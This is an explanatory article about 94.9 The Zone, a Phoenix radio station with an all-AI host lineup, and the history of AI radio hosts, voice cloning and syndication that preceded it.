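# 94.9 The Zone: the Phoenix radio station launched with an all-AI lineup of hosts

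## The station and how music radio works

94.9 The Zone is a music radio station in Phoenix, Arizona. Zelus Media Group, which then owned four full-power FM stations in the area, launched it at 9:49 on the morning of January 15, 2026, with a format from a supplier called SonicTrek.ai. Every presenter is an AI host. A language model writes the host's words, and a synthetic voice speaks them. Each voice is modelled on a real broadcaster who has licensed it for this use. The station plays Adult Album Alternative, or Triple A, a rock-based format for adults that mixes new songs with old ones and relies on hosts who know the records. American stations had tried AI hosts before, but only alongside live or recorded people, while The Zone had no people on the air. The trade paper Radio Ink reported this in *Phoenix Station Launches US Radio's First All-AI On-Air Lineup*.

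### The signal

An American FM station can carry extra digital programmes alongside its main one, using a system called HD Radio. The Zone is the second programme, or HD2 subchannel, of 103.9 FM, which is licensed to the suburb of Gilbert. (The call sign of 103.9 was KZON at the launch. Those letters moved to 95.1 in November 2026, and 103.9 is now KMVA.) Only an HD Radio receiver can pick up an HD2 subchannel, so Zelus also feeds the programme to K235CB, a translator that ordinary radios can receive at 94.9 FM. A translator is a low-power FM transmitter that repeats another station's signal on a different frequency. The Zone also streams online, according to Radio Online's *The Zone Returns to Phoenix as AI-Infused Triple A*.

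The programming takes this indirect route because of licensing rules. The Federal Communications Commission created translators in 1970 for places where distance or mountains spoil reception, and its rules require them to repeat another station's signal rather than originate programming, apart from limited fund-raising. An HD2 subchannel supplies that signal while the parent station keeps its main signal for another format, in this case the pop music of "Hot 97.5/103.9". K235CB is licensed to Chandler, next to Gilbert, where 103.9 already comes in at full power, so the translator makes up for a shortage of HD receivers rather than poor reception.

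A translator may use at most 250 watts, and less where its antenna is high or its surroundings require it, according to Radio World's *An Overview of the FM Translator Rules*. K235CB has the full 250. Riviera Broadcasting, an earlier owner of the Phoenix stations, bought its construction permit for $245,000, according to RadioInsight's *FCC Applications 731 More Power For NYC Translator*, and planned to transmit from the tower farm on South Mountain, at the southern edge of the city. Zelus's full-power stations are much more powerful, according to the technical figures in the RAMP newsletter's *DVMG Phoenix Sold To Mike Cutchall*.

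| Frequency | Call sign at the launch | Power | Antenna | Programme in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94.9 | K235CB | 250 watts | On South Mountain | The Zone |
| 95.1 | KOAI | 41,000 watts | 2,786 feet above average terrain | The Wow Factor (oldies) |
| 97.5 | KMVA | 42,000 watts | 2,786 feet | Hot 97.5/103.9 (pop) |
| 98.3 | KKFR | 41,000 watts | 2,795 feet | Power 98.3 (hip hop) |
| 103.9 | KZON | 100,000 watts | 620 feet | Hot 97.5/103.9 (pop) |

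Stations differ less in reach than in wattage. In open space, the strength of a radio signal falls in proportion to distance and rises with the square root of the power, so the 400-fold power difference between 103.9 and 94.9 would give the stronger station 20 times the range (√400 = 20). Hills and the horizon reduce that advantage. Antenna height also matters, because FM signals travel roughly in a straight line.

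The 94.9 signal covers parts of downtown Phoenix, Scottsdale and the eastern suburbs, including Tempe, the home of Arizona State University, according to *94.9 The Zone Brings Adult Alternative To Phoenix* by Lance Venta (2026), who publishes the trade site RadioInsight. When the translator first came on the air, Venta's *Phoenix' Oasis Adds Second Signal* described a directional signal that also reached Mesa. The 95.1 signal covers the north and west of the metropolitan area. Hobbyists disagreed about how much 94.9 is worth in the RadioDiscussions forum thread *K235CB 94.9*. One of them, going by the coverage maps, wondered why Zelus would bother with so small a part of the city. Another reported receiving both 94.9 and 95.1 perfectly indoors in northeast Mesa. These anonymous posts need not conflict, because the maps show the area in which the FCC protects a station from interference, and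 a signal often carries beyond it.

### How a music station fills a day

A station starts with a format, which defines what music it plays, for whom, and with what sort of talk between songs. A program director chooses a library of songs to fit the format. Since the late 1970s, software has handled most of the work that follows. A music scheduling system is a database of every song in rotation, together with rules for ordering them. A rule might set a minimum time between songs by the same artist, prevent a song that played at noon today from playing at noon tomorrow, or limit which tempos can follow each other. The system uses these rules to produce a playlist for each hour in advance. On most commercial music stations, hosts are given this playlist, though many listeners think hosts choose the songs themselves.

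Commercials, imaging and breaks go in next. Imaging is recorded material that names the station and gives it a character, most often a slogan that runs for a few seconds between songs. In *First Listen*, Sean Ross (2026), a programming consultant who reviews new stations for RadioInsight, collected some of The Zone's slogans. Two of them, "Where Music Matters" and "We understand Phoenix. We understand Arizona," would suit any Triple A station. A third, "powered by intelligence, guided by taste," refers to the station's use of AI. A break is a short talk segment in which a host might name the last song, mention a concert on Saturday or give the weather.

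Automation software then plays everything from a log, a list of audio files and times, starting each item as the one before it ends. A live host can open the microphone at the marked places, or the station can run with nobody in the building. A recorded break is another audio file in the log, and it plays the same way whether a host read it last week in another state or a computer generated it.

Recording breaks in advance saves a station owner most of a host's time. If a host does four thirty-second breaks an hour, a four-hour shift contains eight minutes of talk. A live host has to be there for all four hours, but a host who records the breaks in one sitting can finish well within an hour and start on a shift for another city.

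### How live hosts became scarce

The radio industry calls that second method voice tracking. FM stations were already doing it in the 1970s with reels of tape and cartridges, mainly to cover the hours when few people were listening. Computers made it easy, and then a change in the law led to owners who could use it on a large scale.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 abolished the national limit on the number of radio stations one company could own and let one company own up to eight in the largest cities. Clear Channel Communications, now called iHeartMedia, had about 40 stations before the Act and more than 1,200 by 2002. From 1996 to 2002, the number of companies owning commercial stations fell by about a third, although the number of stations rose slightly. A company with hundreds of stations doesn't need separate hosts for each, because one good host can record breaks for a dozen of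 them. Many of the new groups needed the savings because they had borrowed heavily to buy their stations.

Michael Cutchall, the head of Zelus, worked during those years for radio companies involved in the mergers. According to the career summary in *More On Zelus Media Acquisition Of Desert Valley Media Group* (Venta, 2024), he was chief operating officer of Prism Radio Partners from 1992 to 1996, then a regional vice president at SFX Broadcasting, which had bought Prism. He was an executive vice president at AMFM Broadcasting from 1998 to 2002. Clear Channel bought AMFM in 2000.

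Syndication saves more than voice tracking because one programme serves every station that takes it. The morning show *Anna & Raven* passed 100 stations in October 2026, and one of the newest was Sunny 104.3 in Phoenix (Venta (2026), in *Anna & Raven Cross 100 With Phoenix and York Launches*). Zelus also buys syndicated shows. When the presenter Maddie Reis left its pop stations in August 2025, the company filled the morning slot with *Brooke & Jeffrey*, which is made in Seattle (Venta (2025), in *Hot 97.5 Phoenix Adds Brooke & Jeffrey*). Zelus had therefore used a conventional practice to replace a departing host with a voice from another city five months before The Zone launched.

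The last step is to have no host. Radio people call such a station "jockless", from "disc jockey". Songs and imaging fill the whole schedule, and witty recorded slogans can give the station some personality. Stations in the Adult Hits format, many of which go by a first name such as Jack or Bob, made the lack of hosts a selling point.

The 1996 Act was only part of the cause, because syndication was already cheap in the 1980s. In 1986 the station at 101.5, the frequency that later carried the first Zone, switched to satellite-fed soft rock with a local host only in the morning. By 1989 a new owner had made it entirely live and local again. An owner who wanted to stand out could still decide that hosts were worth paying for. After consolidation, fewer owners were making that decision, each for many more stations.

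### Phoenix before the launch

The first Zone began on July 31, 1992, when Sundance Broadcasting, which had just bought 101.5, gave it the call sign KZON and a Triple A format. The station kept the Zone name after dropping that format. Over the next decade it moved through modern rock and two softer pop formats, then returned to modern rock in 2000. Its hosts in the 1990s included Mary McCann, known as "The Bone Mama", and Leah Miller, whose programme *Leah's Local Zone* played only local acts. Phoenix New Times' *This iconic Phoenix alternative station returns after decades away* ranks the old KZON below two other alternative stations, The Edge and KUKQ, in long-time residents' affections, but credits it with a loyal following.

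KZON turned to syndication in 2002, when it picked up Howard Stern's national morning show. Stern left for satellite radio at the end of 2005, and in January 2006 CBS Radio, by then the owner, replaced most of the music with talk, largely from syndicated hosts. KZON's old frequency now carries a Top 40 station owned by Audacy, a national group, which still broadcasts from South Mountain at 100,000 watts. The new Zone broadcasts from the same mountain at 250 watts. It uses the old name and logo, and a voice model of one of the old presenters, Kevin Malvey.

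The frequency 94.9 has a shorter history, and for most of it the translator extended the coverage of 95.1. That station's main transmitter is near Crown King, about 50 miles northwest of Phoenix, and its signal is weak in the eastern suburbs. Riviera switched on the translator, K235CB, in April 2015 to cover them. At that point 95.1 had a soft pop format called The Oasis, and for a time it also carried *Delilah*, a syndicated evening show.

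On September 30, 2019, both frequencies changed to The Wow Factor, a format that veteran programmer John Sebastian had devised for baby boomers. It mixed pop, rock, soul and country from seven decades on one playlist, and it never had hosts. Ross describes it as a favourite among readers of his column, though some of them would have liked it to have hosts.

Riviera, which had become Desert Valley Media Group, agreed in August 2024 to sell its Phoenix stations to Zelus for $3.25 million. The sale covered four full-power stations and two translators, with $2 million due at closing and a promissory note for the rest. Cutchall had run the stations for Riviera from 2015 to 2020. Sun City Communications, which he ran from 2002 to 2010, had bought one of them, 95.1, for $18.7 million in 2004. The 2024 price for the whole group was about a sixth of that, before adjusting for inflation. Buyers base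 their offers on what they expect a station to earn, and a price this low implies that there is little money for a staff of presenters on a 250-watt signal.

Zelus had been an esports and recreational gaming business, and Radio Ink's *Cutchall's Zelus Media Takes Over Three Phoenix Radio Stations* called the deal its first venture into radio. Zelus began operating the stations on September 1, 2024, under a local marketing agreement, a contract that lets a buyer run stations while the FCC considers the sale. Cutchall and the chief operating officer, Brian Dubiski, each took 45% of the company, and the chief revenue officer, Art Morales, took 10%. In February 2025 Dubiski arranged to raise his share to 70%, for $1,000 and a capital contribution of $3 million, and Cutchall's fell to 30% (Venta (2025), in *Station Sales Week Of 2/28*). The new capital was close to the price of the whole group,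 which suggests that the stations needed money. Zelus has since agreed to sell one of them, 97.5, for $1.5 million (Venta (2026), in *Hot On The Move In Phoenix*).

The Wow Factor stayed on 95.1 when The Zone took over 94.9. Ross calls 94.9 the more central of the two signals, so Zelus gave the experiment the better location but a much smaller transmitter. The Wow Factor had played on 94.9 for more than six years without presenters, so none lost a shift there that morning.

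## The first AI radio hosts, 2023 to 2024

On February 23, 2023, Futuri Media, an Ohio company that sells software to radio and television stations, introduced RadioGPT for stations without DJs, such as The Wow Factor. In its launch announcement, Futuri (2023) promised "the world's first 100% AI-driven radio hosts" and argued that no station should again run a shift with only recorded slogans between songs. A station could buy the hosts for one shift or for the whole day. Daniel Anstandig, the chief executive, later claimed in the Reuters Institute's *Is it possible to build a local radio station powered by AI?* that fewer than 30% of North American stations had more than four hours a day of live, local, human-hosted programming.

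The demonstration recording unsettled people in the radio business, and Ross (2023) collected their reactions in *With New AI Comes New Questions*. The radio writer James Cridland had expected to oppose the product but was irritated to find it "rather good". One presenter told Ross he had hoped for a few more years in the job before this happened.

### How RadioGPT makes a break

The process starts with TopicPulse, a tool Futuri already had. It scans Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and about 250,000 news sources to find topics people in one city are discussing. For Phoenix, these might include a freeway closure, a basketball result and a newly announced concert.

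A language model then writes a script about the topic. RadioGPT used OpenAI's GPT-3 at its launch and later GPT-4. Somebody has to give the model written instructions describing the host's character, the audience and the length of the break, or the script won't be tailored to the station.

Next, a voice model turns the script into an audio file. Stations could pick a ready-made voice, combine two or three as co-hosts, or train the system on their own presenters. Finally, Futuri's software sends the file to the station's automation system, which plays it between songs.

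In November 2023 the company renamed the product AudioAI. According to Futuri (2023), the new version used several language models and added voices from the outside suppliers ElevenLabs, PlayHT and Resemble AI. It could also produce weather reports from current conditions at any hour. SonicTrek, which supplies The Zone, later built its formats on TopicPulse.

A person can drop a topic, rewrite a script, listen to the file or take it out of the log at any stage, but the process doesn't require anyone to do so. People do help produce TopicPulse's material, as Cridland pointed out. The Reuters Institute's interviewer asked Anstandig how the tool would avoid repeating the false rumours that circulate on social media during a riot. He answered that TopicPulse suppresses items that look like spam or lack a basis, and shows credible sources beside a trending topic. He added that broadcasters "are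 always ultimately responsible" for what they air. The sources help only if somebody at the station reads them, and a station that bought the system for its speed has little time to do so.

### How a voice model copies a person

A voice model is a neural network, software that learns a task from examples. Building one from scratch takes thousands of hours of recorded speech from many people, with transcripts so that the network can learn how written words correspond to sounds. Copying one more person takes far less, because the trained network can already produce speech and needs to learn only what is particular to the new voice. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, a system that could imitate a stranger from a three-second sample. A longer recording gives a better copy, since three seconds contain few of a speaker's habits. The recording should be free of music and echo,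 which the network may copy along with the voice. Radio presenters are convenient subjects because their employers have hours of clean recordings of them.

A supplier can train the network further on recordings of a person's voice, or leave the network unchanged and give it a short sample for reference each time it generates speech. Either method can be quick. ElevenLabs, whose software produced an Australian AI host called Thy, reports that her voice was live within an hour of the samples' upload.

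The software first spells out a new script as a person would read it. "94.9" becomes "ninety-four nine", and "Dr." becomes "Doctor" before a name but "Drive" in an address. Many systems then convert the words into phonemes, the separate sounds of a language. The software also condenses the sample of the speaker into a list of numbers, often a few hundred, called a speaker embedding. Two recordings of the same person yield similar lists even if the words differ. The network uses the phonemes and the embedding to predict a compact description of the sound, such as the energy at each pitch in each hundredth of a second. Another network expands that description into a sound wave. At the common rate of 24,000 values a second, a 20-second break of about fifty words contains 480,000 values.

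The same text can be read aloud in many ways. The network learns P(sound | text, speaker), the probability of each possible recording given the words and the voice. Timbre, the quality that makes a voice recognisable, hardly varies among the likely recordings. It depends largely on the shape of the speaker's throat and mouth, so almost any second of tape reveals it.

Rhythm and emphasis depend on what the speaker means. In the sentence "She's playing Tempe on Saturday," a host would stress "Tempe" if the singer usually skips the suburbs, and "Saturday" if the promoter had just moved the show from Friday, though the written words are the same. A network that always produces an average reading sounds flat, while one that samples from the plausible readings sounds livelier but sometimes stresses the wrong word. Live hosts also pace themselves to the record, finishing a sentence just before the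 singing starts, but a voice model that receives only a script has no information about the record's timing.

### What 96 breaks a day require

A station that aired four 20-second breaks an hour around the clock would broadcast 96 breaks and 32 minutes of speech a day. At 160 words a minute, that is about 53 words a break and 5,100 words a day. Four breaks an hour is on the low side for a hosted station. In *Fresh Listen*, Ross compared Portland stations during the same late-morning hour in August 2023 and heard four breaks on one pop station and five or six on each of four commercial rivals.

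Live hosts would spend 168 hours a week in the studio, equal to more than four full-time jobs. Voice-tracked hosts could record a day's 32 minutes of breaks in 128 minutes, if each break takes four times its own length to allow for preparation and second takes. An AI host needs nobody at a microphone, but a careful station would still have someone read every script, which takes 21 minutes at 240 words a minute, and listen to every file, which takes another 32 minutes.

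| Way of producing the 96 breaks | People's time per day | Latest news a break can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Live hosts | 24 hours | What happened during the last song |
| Voice-tracked hosts | About 2 hours 10 minutes | What the host knew when recording |
| AI hosts, with every break checked | About 55 minutes | What happened before the check |
| AI hosts, unchecked | Almost none | What the software has just picked up |

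On these assumptions, voice tracking saves almost 22 hours a day over live hosts, and an AI host whose output is checked saves only about another hour and a quarter. Any further saving comes from not checking the output. If a person writes the scripts, the AI host saves no more time than voice tracking, because typing 5,100 words at 40 words a minute takes as long as recording them. Some of the early stations seem to have used scripts written by people.

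### Couleur 3 hands over its microphones for a day

Couleur 3 is a French-language music and comedy station run by the Swiss public broadcaster. On April 27, 2023, from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m., it broadcast AI-written scripts read by cloned voices of five of its presenters. Keaten (2023) reported in *‘A.I. is taking your favorite radio by storm’* that the songs were also at least partly composed by AI until the afternoon, when the software began choosing existing records instead.

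The day took three months to prepare, as the station's head, Antoine Multone, explained in the Reuters Institute's *The day AI clones took over a Swiss radio station*. His staff spent two months learning the tools. In the third, they generated the material repeatedly while teaching the system the station's tone, including how long its presenters usually talk. Respeecher, a company that has worked for Hollywood studios, cloned the voices. Multone's biggest worry was that the clones would broadcast false news, so people read every script before it aired. The staff also told the AI to write its hourly bulletins as if for the year 2070, so listeners were unlikely to mistake an item such as a ban on noisy spaceships over Geneva for real news.

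Accounts differ on when listeners learned they were hearing AI. More than a year later, Multone recalled that the station waited to see how people would react and told them at noon. Keaten's report, published the next day, describes a reminder every 20 minutes. Both accounts can be right if the reminders began at noon, though memories were fresher when Keaten wrote.

Hundreds of messages came in that morning. According to Multone, 90% of them found the idea cool but missed a human element, and many asked for the human hosts back. The count is the station's own and covers only listeners who chose to write in. Multone thought the voices were the most impressive part and the texts were good, but the jokes weren't funny. The station has since used AI for work such as transcription, but he wants a person at the microphone.

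### AI Ashley in Portland

Live 95.5, a pop station in Portland, Oregon, introduced "AI Ashley" on June 13, 2023. Its owner, Alpha Media (2023), described it as "the first radio station in the world to have an AI DJ", less than seven weeks after Couleur 3's experiment. Alpha was one of two companies that had tested RadioGPT. Futuri's launch announcement had quoted Alpha's head of content, Phil Becker, who said he had asked an AI to write the quotation.

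The voice belonged to Ashley Elzinga, who lives in Michigan and was already voice-tracking the station's midday shift. She had recently taken a morning job at a Michigan station, so she could no longer record new breaks at short notice. Dylan Salisbury, who ran Live 95.5's programming, told Jacobs (2023), a radio consultant who interviewed the team, that with a clone the staff could produce an item about Taylor Swift in seconds. *Radio broadcasters sound off on artificial intelligence* (Preston, Schaeffer and Dobuski, 2023) reported that Elzinga agreed to the arrangement and was paid for the use of her voice.

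When Jacobs asked Salisbury whether he was writing AI Ashley's show, he answered, "Yes, it's me in its entirety." Salisbury was learning to write from a point of view that wasn't his, and he expected Elzinga to review his scripts and cut words she would never use. RadioGPT could write scripts by itself, and the team may have let it do so at other times. But by Salisbury's account, AI Ashley, the best-known AI host in America, began as a synthetic voice reading scripts that he, a program director, had written.

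Salisbury also promised that AI Ashley would identify itself by that name in every break. Several people who commented on the interview doubted that listeners would know what the name meant. In a video, AI Ashley gives its name when it telephones the winner of a Taylor Swift ticket contest, but Al-Sibai, in *Radio DJ “Celebrates” Her New AI Clone Replacement*, thought it unclear whether the winner understood what that meant. Online, many people mocked Elzinga for promoting software that might take her job. Ross considered her case a weak test of that fear, since she was "replacing herself, not a salaried employee".

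Ross listened to the shift several times that summer. In June, the synthetic voice read the station's phone number with a gap and an odd change of pitch in the middle. More often, the problem came in the second half of a break, when it sounded as though the speaker had forgotten to breathe between sentences. One would expect this from a voice model that reproduces timbre accurately but has to predict the phrasing. However, Ross knew which breaks were synthetic and acknowledged that his expectations might have affected what he heard.

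On June 21 he heard two breaks labelled as AI and two ordinary ones within about an hour. When he returned on August 1, none of the four breaks was labelled as AI, and none sounded synthetic. He thought the AI was either absent that hour or much improved. If Salisbury was keeping his promise, the AI was absent. Although Preston and colleagues credited Live 95.5 with the first AI DJ in the country "for an entire shift", AI Ashley seems to have shared the shift with recordings of the real Elzinga.

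The experiment ended without an announcement or a public explanation from the station. In May 2025 the station hired a human midday host, Tamara Dhia, who had presented for MTV and E! Network. Barrett Media's *Why Saying Goodbye to AI Ashley is a Massive Win for Radio* (2025) celebrated the hire and speculated that listeners had tired of the clone, or that local advertisers did not want one endorsing their products. AI Ashley may have faded from the air long before Dhia arrived, judging by the hour Ross heard in August 2023.

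### Mornings in Virginia, overnights in Iowa

Two smaller American stations went further, and Ross reviewed both in March 2024. WHLF, a soft pop station in South Boston, Virginia, had replaced a live morning show with an AI host called Nicole. KFMW, a rock station in Waterloo, Iowa, had put an AI host called Tori on overnight and was moving her to weekend mornings. Both used Futuri's AudioAI.

Nicole did about six breaks an hour. Mostly she said hello, promoted the station's other programmes, gave the weather or said that the news was next. Her voice reminded Ross of Siri and Alexa. WHLF's owner, Tom Birch, told an industry conference that after six months of adjustments he had received no complaints and lost no audience. Birch had run a national ratings service in the 1980s, but he based his claim about the audience on the number of people streaming the station online. In a small town, they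 may be a small and unusual part of the audience.

KFMW joked about its host, Tori, being fake. She called herself "your favorite fake DJ", and the station played a recorded slogan saying its staff weren't worried about AI taking their jobs any time soon. She also told stories about the songs, and Ross considered this the most ambitious on-air use of the system he had heard since the original demonstration. He thought her most natural line was a shout of "It's time to party!" before a Beastie Boys record. The humour also made her odd cadence less of a problem, because the character was supposed to be fake.

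In October 2025, Ross compared the longer AI breaks of this period to an awkwardly delivered high-school book report. By then he was hearing more fluid speech, and in his January 2026 review of The Zone he blamed the remaining difficulty on the writing. In his experience, AI hosts had suffered from "source material that was meant for print". A reader of his column had made the same complaint in March 2023, saying that the RadioGPT demonstration delivered facts about artists like an encyclopedia article.

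To take an invented example, a newspaper might report that "the Tucson-born singer, whose third album appeared on Friday, will perform at a Tempe theatre on March 14." A host would be more likely to say, "She's from Tucson, the new record's great, and she's in Tempe on the fourteenth." The newspaper sentence packs its facts into clauses so that a reader can take them in at a glance. People don't talk that way, so the sentence would sound unnatural even in a perfect copy of a presenter's voice.

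This diagnosis fits how RadioGPT works, since its language model starts from news stories and posts collected by TopicPulse. It does not explain AI Ashley's trouble with a phone number, which was a fault in the speech itself. But as voice models have improved, weaknesses in the script have become more noticeable.

### A week in Kraków

Radio Kraków, the public broadcaster in Poland's second-largest city, relaunched its channel OFF Radio Kraków on October 22, 2024, with three AI presenters who were invented rather than cloned from real broadcasters. The station gave each one a personality, interests and a computer-generated portrait, hoping to attract younger listeners, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish broadcaster shuts down AI-run radio station after a week following backlash* (2024).

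That same day, one of the AI hosts interviewed Wisława Szymborska, the Nobel Prize-winning poet, who had died in 2012. AI generated her voice and answers. The Szymborska foundation had given permission, but one listener complained on social media that nothing in the broadcast identified the words as artificial. The station's editor, Marcin Pulit, maintained that it had always marked AI content clearly. He had also planned an Independence Day interview with the statesman Józef Piłsudski, who died in 1935.

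It never aired. Mateusz Demski, a journalist who had hosted a show on the channel until August, published an open letter against replacing employees with AI, and more than 23,000 people signed his petition. Pulit ended the experiment, which was planned to last three months, on October 28, after less than a week. He said it had been meant to start a debate and had succeeded, according to ABC News' *Polish radio station abandons use of AI 'presenters' following outcry*.

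The two men disagreed over why about a dozen human presenters had lost their places by August. Pulit insisted that AI had nothing to do with it and that the channel's audience had been "close to zero", according to ABC News' *Polish radio station replaces journalists with AI 'presenters'*. The station said it had merely not renewed temporary contracts. The protest led to the removal of the AI presenters but did not bring the old ones back. OFF Radio Kraków then played music with no presenters at all, which supported the theory that it was cutting costs, according to heise online's *Polish AI program for radio discontinued after just one week*. A channel with almost no listeners might well have dropped its hosts anyway.

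### Thy, the host nobody announced

The Australian company ARN Media was less open than Pulit about using AI. Its Sydney station CADA had a four-hour hip hop show every weekday called *Workdays with Thy*, and for about six months neither the show's web page nor its promotional material disclosed that the host's voice was synthetic.

In April 2025 the Sydney writer Stephanie Coombes asked in her newsletter why Thy had no surname or biography. Thy also said "old school" in exactly the same way in clips from different shows, which a live speaker would be unlikely to do. An ARN project leader then acknowledged the use of AI in a since-deleted LinkedIn post, writing "No mic, no studio, just code and vibes," according to The Independent's *Australian radio station secretly used an AI host for six months*.

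Thy is a real person. She works in ARN's finance department and agreed to the cloning, and the show's page used her name and photograph, according to radioinfo. She was not a broadcaster, and her clone presented the daily show without her sitting at a microphone.

It is less clear who wrote her words. Radioinfo reported that AI generated both the voice and the content of each break. In The Carpet's *Radio's Most Cynical AI Experiment Just Got Exposed*, Coombes wrote that because ElevenLabs' software turns text into speech, a person had to type out every sentence and then load the files into the station's automation system. It is plausible that a person loaded the files, but a language model could have written the text. Who wrote the scripts affects Coombes's conclusion that ARN saved little. She put the cost of a casual human presenter at about 35,000 Australian dollars a year and suspected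 that the ElevenLabs contract cost about as much. If someone was also typing the scripts, a junior presenter might have been cheaper.

Australian rules did not require ARN to disclose its use of AI. As radioinfo noted, ElevenLabs' policy did require disclosure from customers who use its services to power AI agents. But the policy refers to people "interacting with AI", and it is debatable whether listening to a prerecorded break counts. Teresa Lim, vice president of the Australian Association of Voice Actors, said that ARN had deceived its audience. She also objected to the choice of an Asian woman's voice in an industry that puts few Asian women on air.

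In the last ratings survey before the news broke, CADA gained 14,000 listeners in Sydney, its second-best result there, according to WorldDAB's *CADA tops DAB+ listening in Sydney* (2025). The figure covers the whole station, so it doesn't show whether people liked Thy or how they would have reacted had they known Thy was AI. ARN described the trial as a lesson in the "unique value that personalities bring", but Barrett Media reported that it was still using Thy about two weeks after the disclosure.

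Since July 1, 2026, Australia's commercial radio code of practice has required stations to tell listeners when a synthetic voice presents a regular programme or a news bulletin. The regulator, ACMA, announced the change in *AI disclosure required under new commercial radio rules* (2026). It has also asked broadcasters to apply the same safeguards voluntarily to their on-demand streaming services, and warned that it may write new rules if they don't.

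## SonicTrek and the licensing of hosts' voices, 2024 to 2025

SonicTrek.ai, which supplies The Zone, began as a plan for radio without hosts. Its founder, Jimmy Risk, had the idea in 2021 and worked on the format with a group of radio veterans. By mid-2024 he had concluded that AI would shape the future of audio, and he added an AI host to his format, Phoebe. Risk gave this account in a comment on Ross's October 2025 review of Phoebe.

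Risk said he called Daniel Anstandig at Futuri and then recruited Joel Denver, Dennis Constantine and Mike Agovino, in that order. Denver had edited the Top 40 pages of the trade paper Radio & Records before starting All Access, an online trade paper, in 1995. Constantine, a programmer, was best known for building KBCO, a Triple A station near Denver, Colorado. Agovino had worked for the advertising sales firms Katz and Clear Channel Radio Sales, according to Country Aircheck's *Industry Vets Launch SonicTrek.ai*, and co-founded the audio technology company Triton Digital. Risk joked that the team were in their sixties and seventies.

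Denver gave a less grand account of his recruitment in a podcast interview, BRANDwidth on Demand's *AI Won't Kill Radio. Indecision Might*. He said Risk had accidentally wrecked his own computer and asked him for copies of some lost emails, then offered him a job about a week later. Denver said Phoebe was already running by then, but Risk credits Constantine, who joined after Denver, with creating it. Constantine may have rebuilt an earlier version.

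Denver also said the team had needed 15 or 16 months to get the voices right. The company had four formats when he spoke, which puts the interview between October 2025 and January 2026, so the work began between June and October 2024. That fits Risk's date for the turn to AI.

SonicTrek launched publicly on October 15, 2025, with Denver as chief executive, Agovino as chief revenue officer and Futuri as the technology partner. SonicTrek calls its formats "AI-infused", meaning that people plan the music and style, while AI provides the voices and carries out the plans.

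### The four opening formats

Venta (2025) reported in *Joel Denver & Mike Agovino Launch AI-Driven Syndication Company* that each format had a veteran programmer. RAMP's later announcement, *SonicTrek.AI Welcomes Cat Thomas*, named three of the hosts.

| Format | Music | Programmer | Person behind the AI host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoebe: Curiously Alternative | Alternative, aimed mainly at women | Dennis Constantine | Not named |
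| Starship | Classic Rock, including lesser-known album tracks | Created by Lee Abrams, programmed by Constantine | Paul Jackson, as "Zax" |
| MyCountry | Country | Charlie Cook | Suzanne Alexander |
| Cool Classics | Classic Hits | Brian Kelly | Randi West |

Abrams developed the "Superstars" album-rock format in the 1970s and was the first head of programming at XM, the satellite radio service. Cook had run Country programming for Cumulus, a large station group, and Kelly had run programming for Audacy's Top 40 stations. Denver said Cook, who lived about 20 minutes away, agreed to join after 20 minutes of lunch. Alexander already had an audience from RFD-TV, a rural television channel. Jackson normally goes by "Jax", but SonicTrek changed a letter because the name was too close to Jack FM, the best-known Adult Hits brand.

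Phoebe is a character, and the launch coverage doesn't identify the person who voices her. Barrett Media's *SonicTrek.ai Launches Four Syndication Audio Formats in Collaboration With Futuri Media* describes a virtual host "voiced by real talent". Denver wrote on Facebook that working presenters had "created a voice library" for the company, according to RBR's *Denver, Agovino Partner For AI-Driven Radio Offering*. A voice library is a set of recordings that software can use to build a voice model.

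### A finished format instead of a tool

*Radio Stations Test AI DJs* explains that stations using Futuri's RadioGPT tool (later called AudioAI) choose the songs, the host's voice and character, and how closely to check the scripts.

SonicTrek makes those decisions once and sells the resulting programming to stations. A station gets the songs, AI hosts, imaging and breaks, and provides a signal and people to sell commercials. Anstandig called the arrangement "plug-and-play" in Radio Ink's *SonicTrek.ai Launches AI Syndication Platform With Futuri*.

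The satellite-fed formats of the 1980s were also complete, but their hosts spoke to every station at once, so they couldn't talk about any particular city. Agovino presented SonicTrek as the answer to "the long-failed promise of localized syndication". RBR thought it might end syndicated formats, and possibly the widespread use of voice tracking.

Localized breaks are harder to supervise than syndicated ones. One person can check a conventional syndicated show for all its stations. If an AI host does 96 breaks a day and each city gets its own, someone has to read and hear every break for every city, which takes about 55 minutes per city. For 50 stations that comes to almost 46 hours a day, or full shifts for six people. The supplier could hire those people, leave the checking to stations that bought the format because they had no staff, or let the breaks air unchecked.

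SonicTrek hired some people to work on content. Amanda Hensel, who had edited the website Taste of Country for 14 years, became content coordinator for MyCountry, according to RAMP's *SonicTrek.ai Welcomes Amanda Hensel*. She is based in Austin, so she would work remotely for most cities, as a voice-tracking host does. SonicTrek had no affiliates until The Zone signed on in January 2026, so the amount of checking its staff would have to do was still hypothetical in 2025.

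### Ross listens to Phoebe

On launch day, Phoebe was available as a demonstration stream, presented as a fictional Washington, D.C. station with the invented call sign KPBE. Real call signs east of the Mississippi nearly always begin with W. Ross listened for an hour.

Between songs by Coldplay, Sublime, INXS and others, he heard short recorded jokes in Phoebe's character. In one, she set a goal of skipping the gym and found it "easier than I thought". Phoebe also worked as a host, commenting on the songs and sometimes mocking them, reading a community calendar and giving the local weather. One slogan described the station as "powered by AI, made for Washington, D.C."

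Ross saw a sensible idea in this. Adult Hits stations with names like Jack already have a fictional character, whose lines are written by a staff writer and recorded by an actor. Letting that character introduce songs is a smaller change than replacing a live presenter with a clone, and listeners already know that Jack doesn't exist. But the software's lines have to be as funny as the writer's, and Ross found Phoebe's remarks "sometimes funny, sometimes random".

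The more fluid speech that Ross noticed may be partly due to easier material. In this hour Phoebe mostly riffed on the weather and public service announcements, which are short and need little explanation. She didn't attempt any of the longer, news-based items that had tripped up earlier AI hosts.

### What localization would involve

SonicTrek's main selling point is localization, which means fitting talk and music to one city. The launch announcement in RAMP's *SonicTrek.ai* advertises "100% localized" formats. Denver explains what he means by localization most fully in his podcast interview.

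He started with the weakness of voice tracking. In many cities, he said, only the morning show is live, and hosts record everything else three to six days ahead. A host who records Saturday's shift on Tuesday can't mention a concert announced on Thursday or a storm that arrives on Friday. The delay is partly due to how companies schedule the work, since a host with a microphone at home can replace a break in a few minutes. But a host who covers a dozen stations is unlikely to do that for each one.

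SonicTrek's AI hosts, by contrast, are supposed to use Futuri's software to keep up with what is happening in the city, including concerts, family events, new releases by older artists, and memories of famous shows in local halls. Most of this is easy to automate because concert listings and weather forecasts are available as data. Mistakes would usually do little harm.

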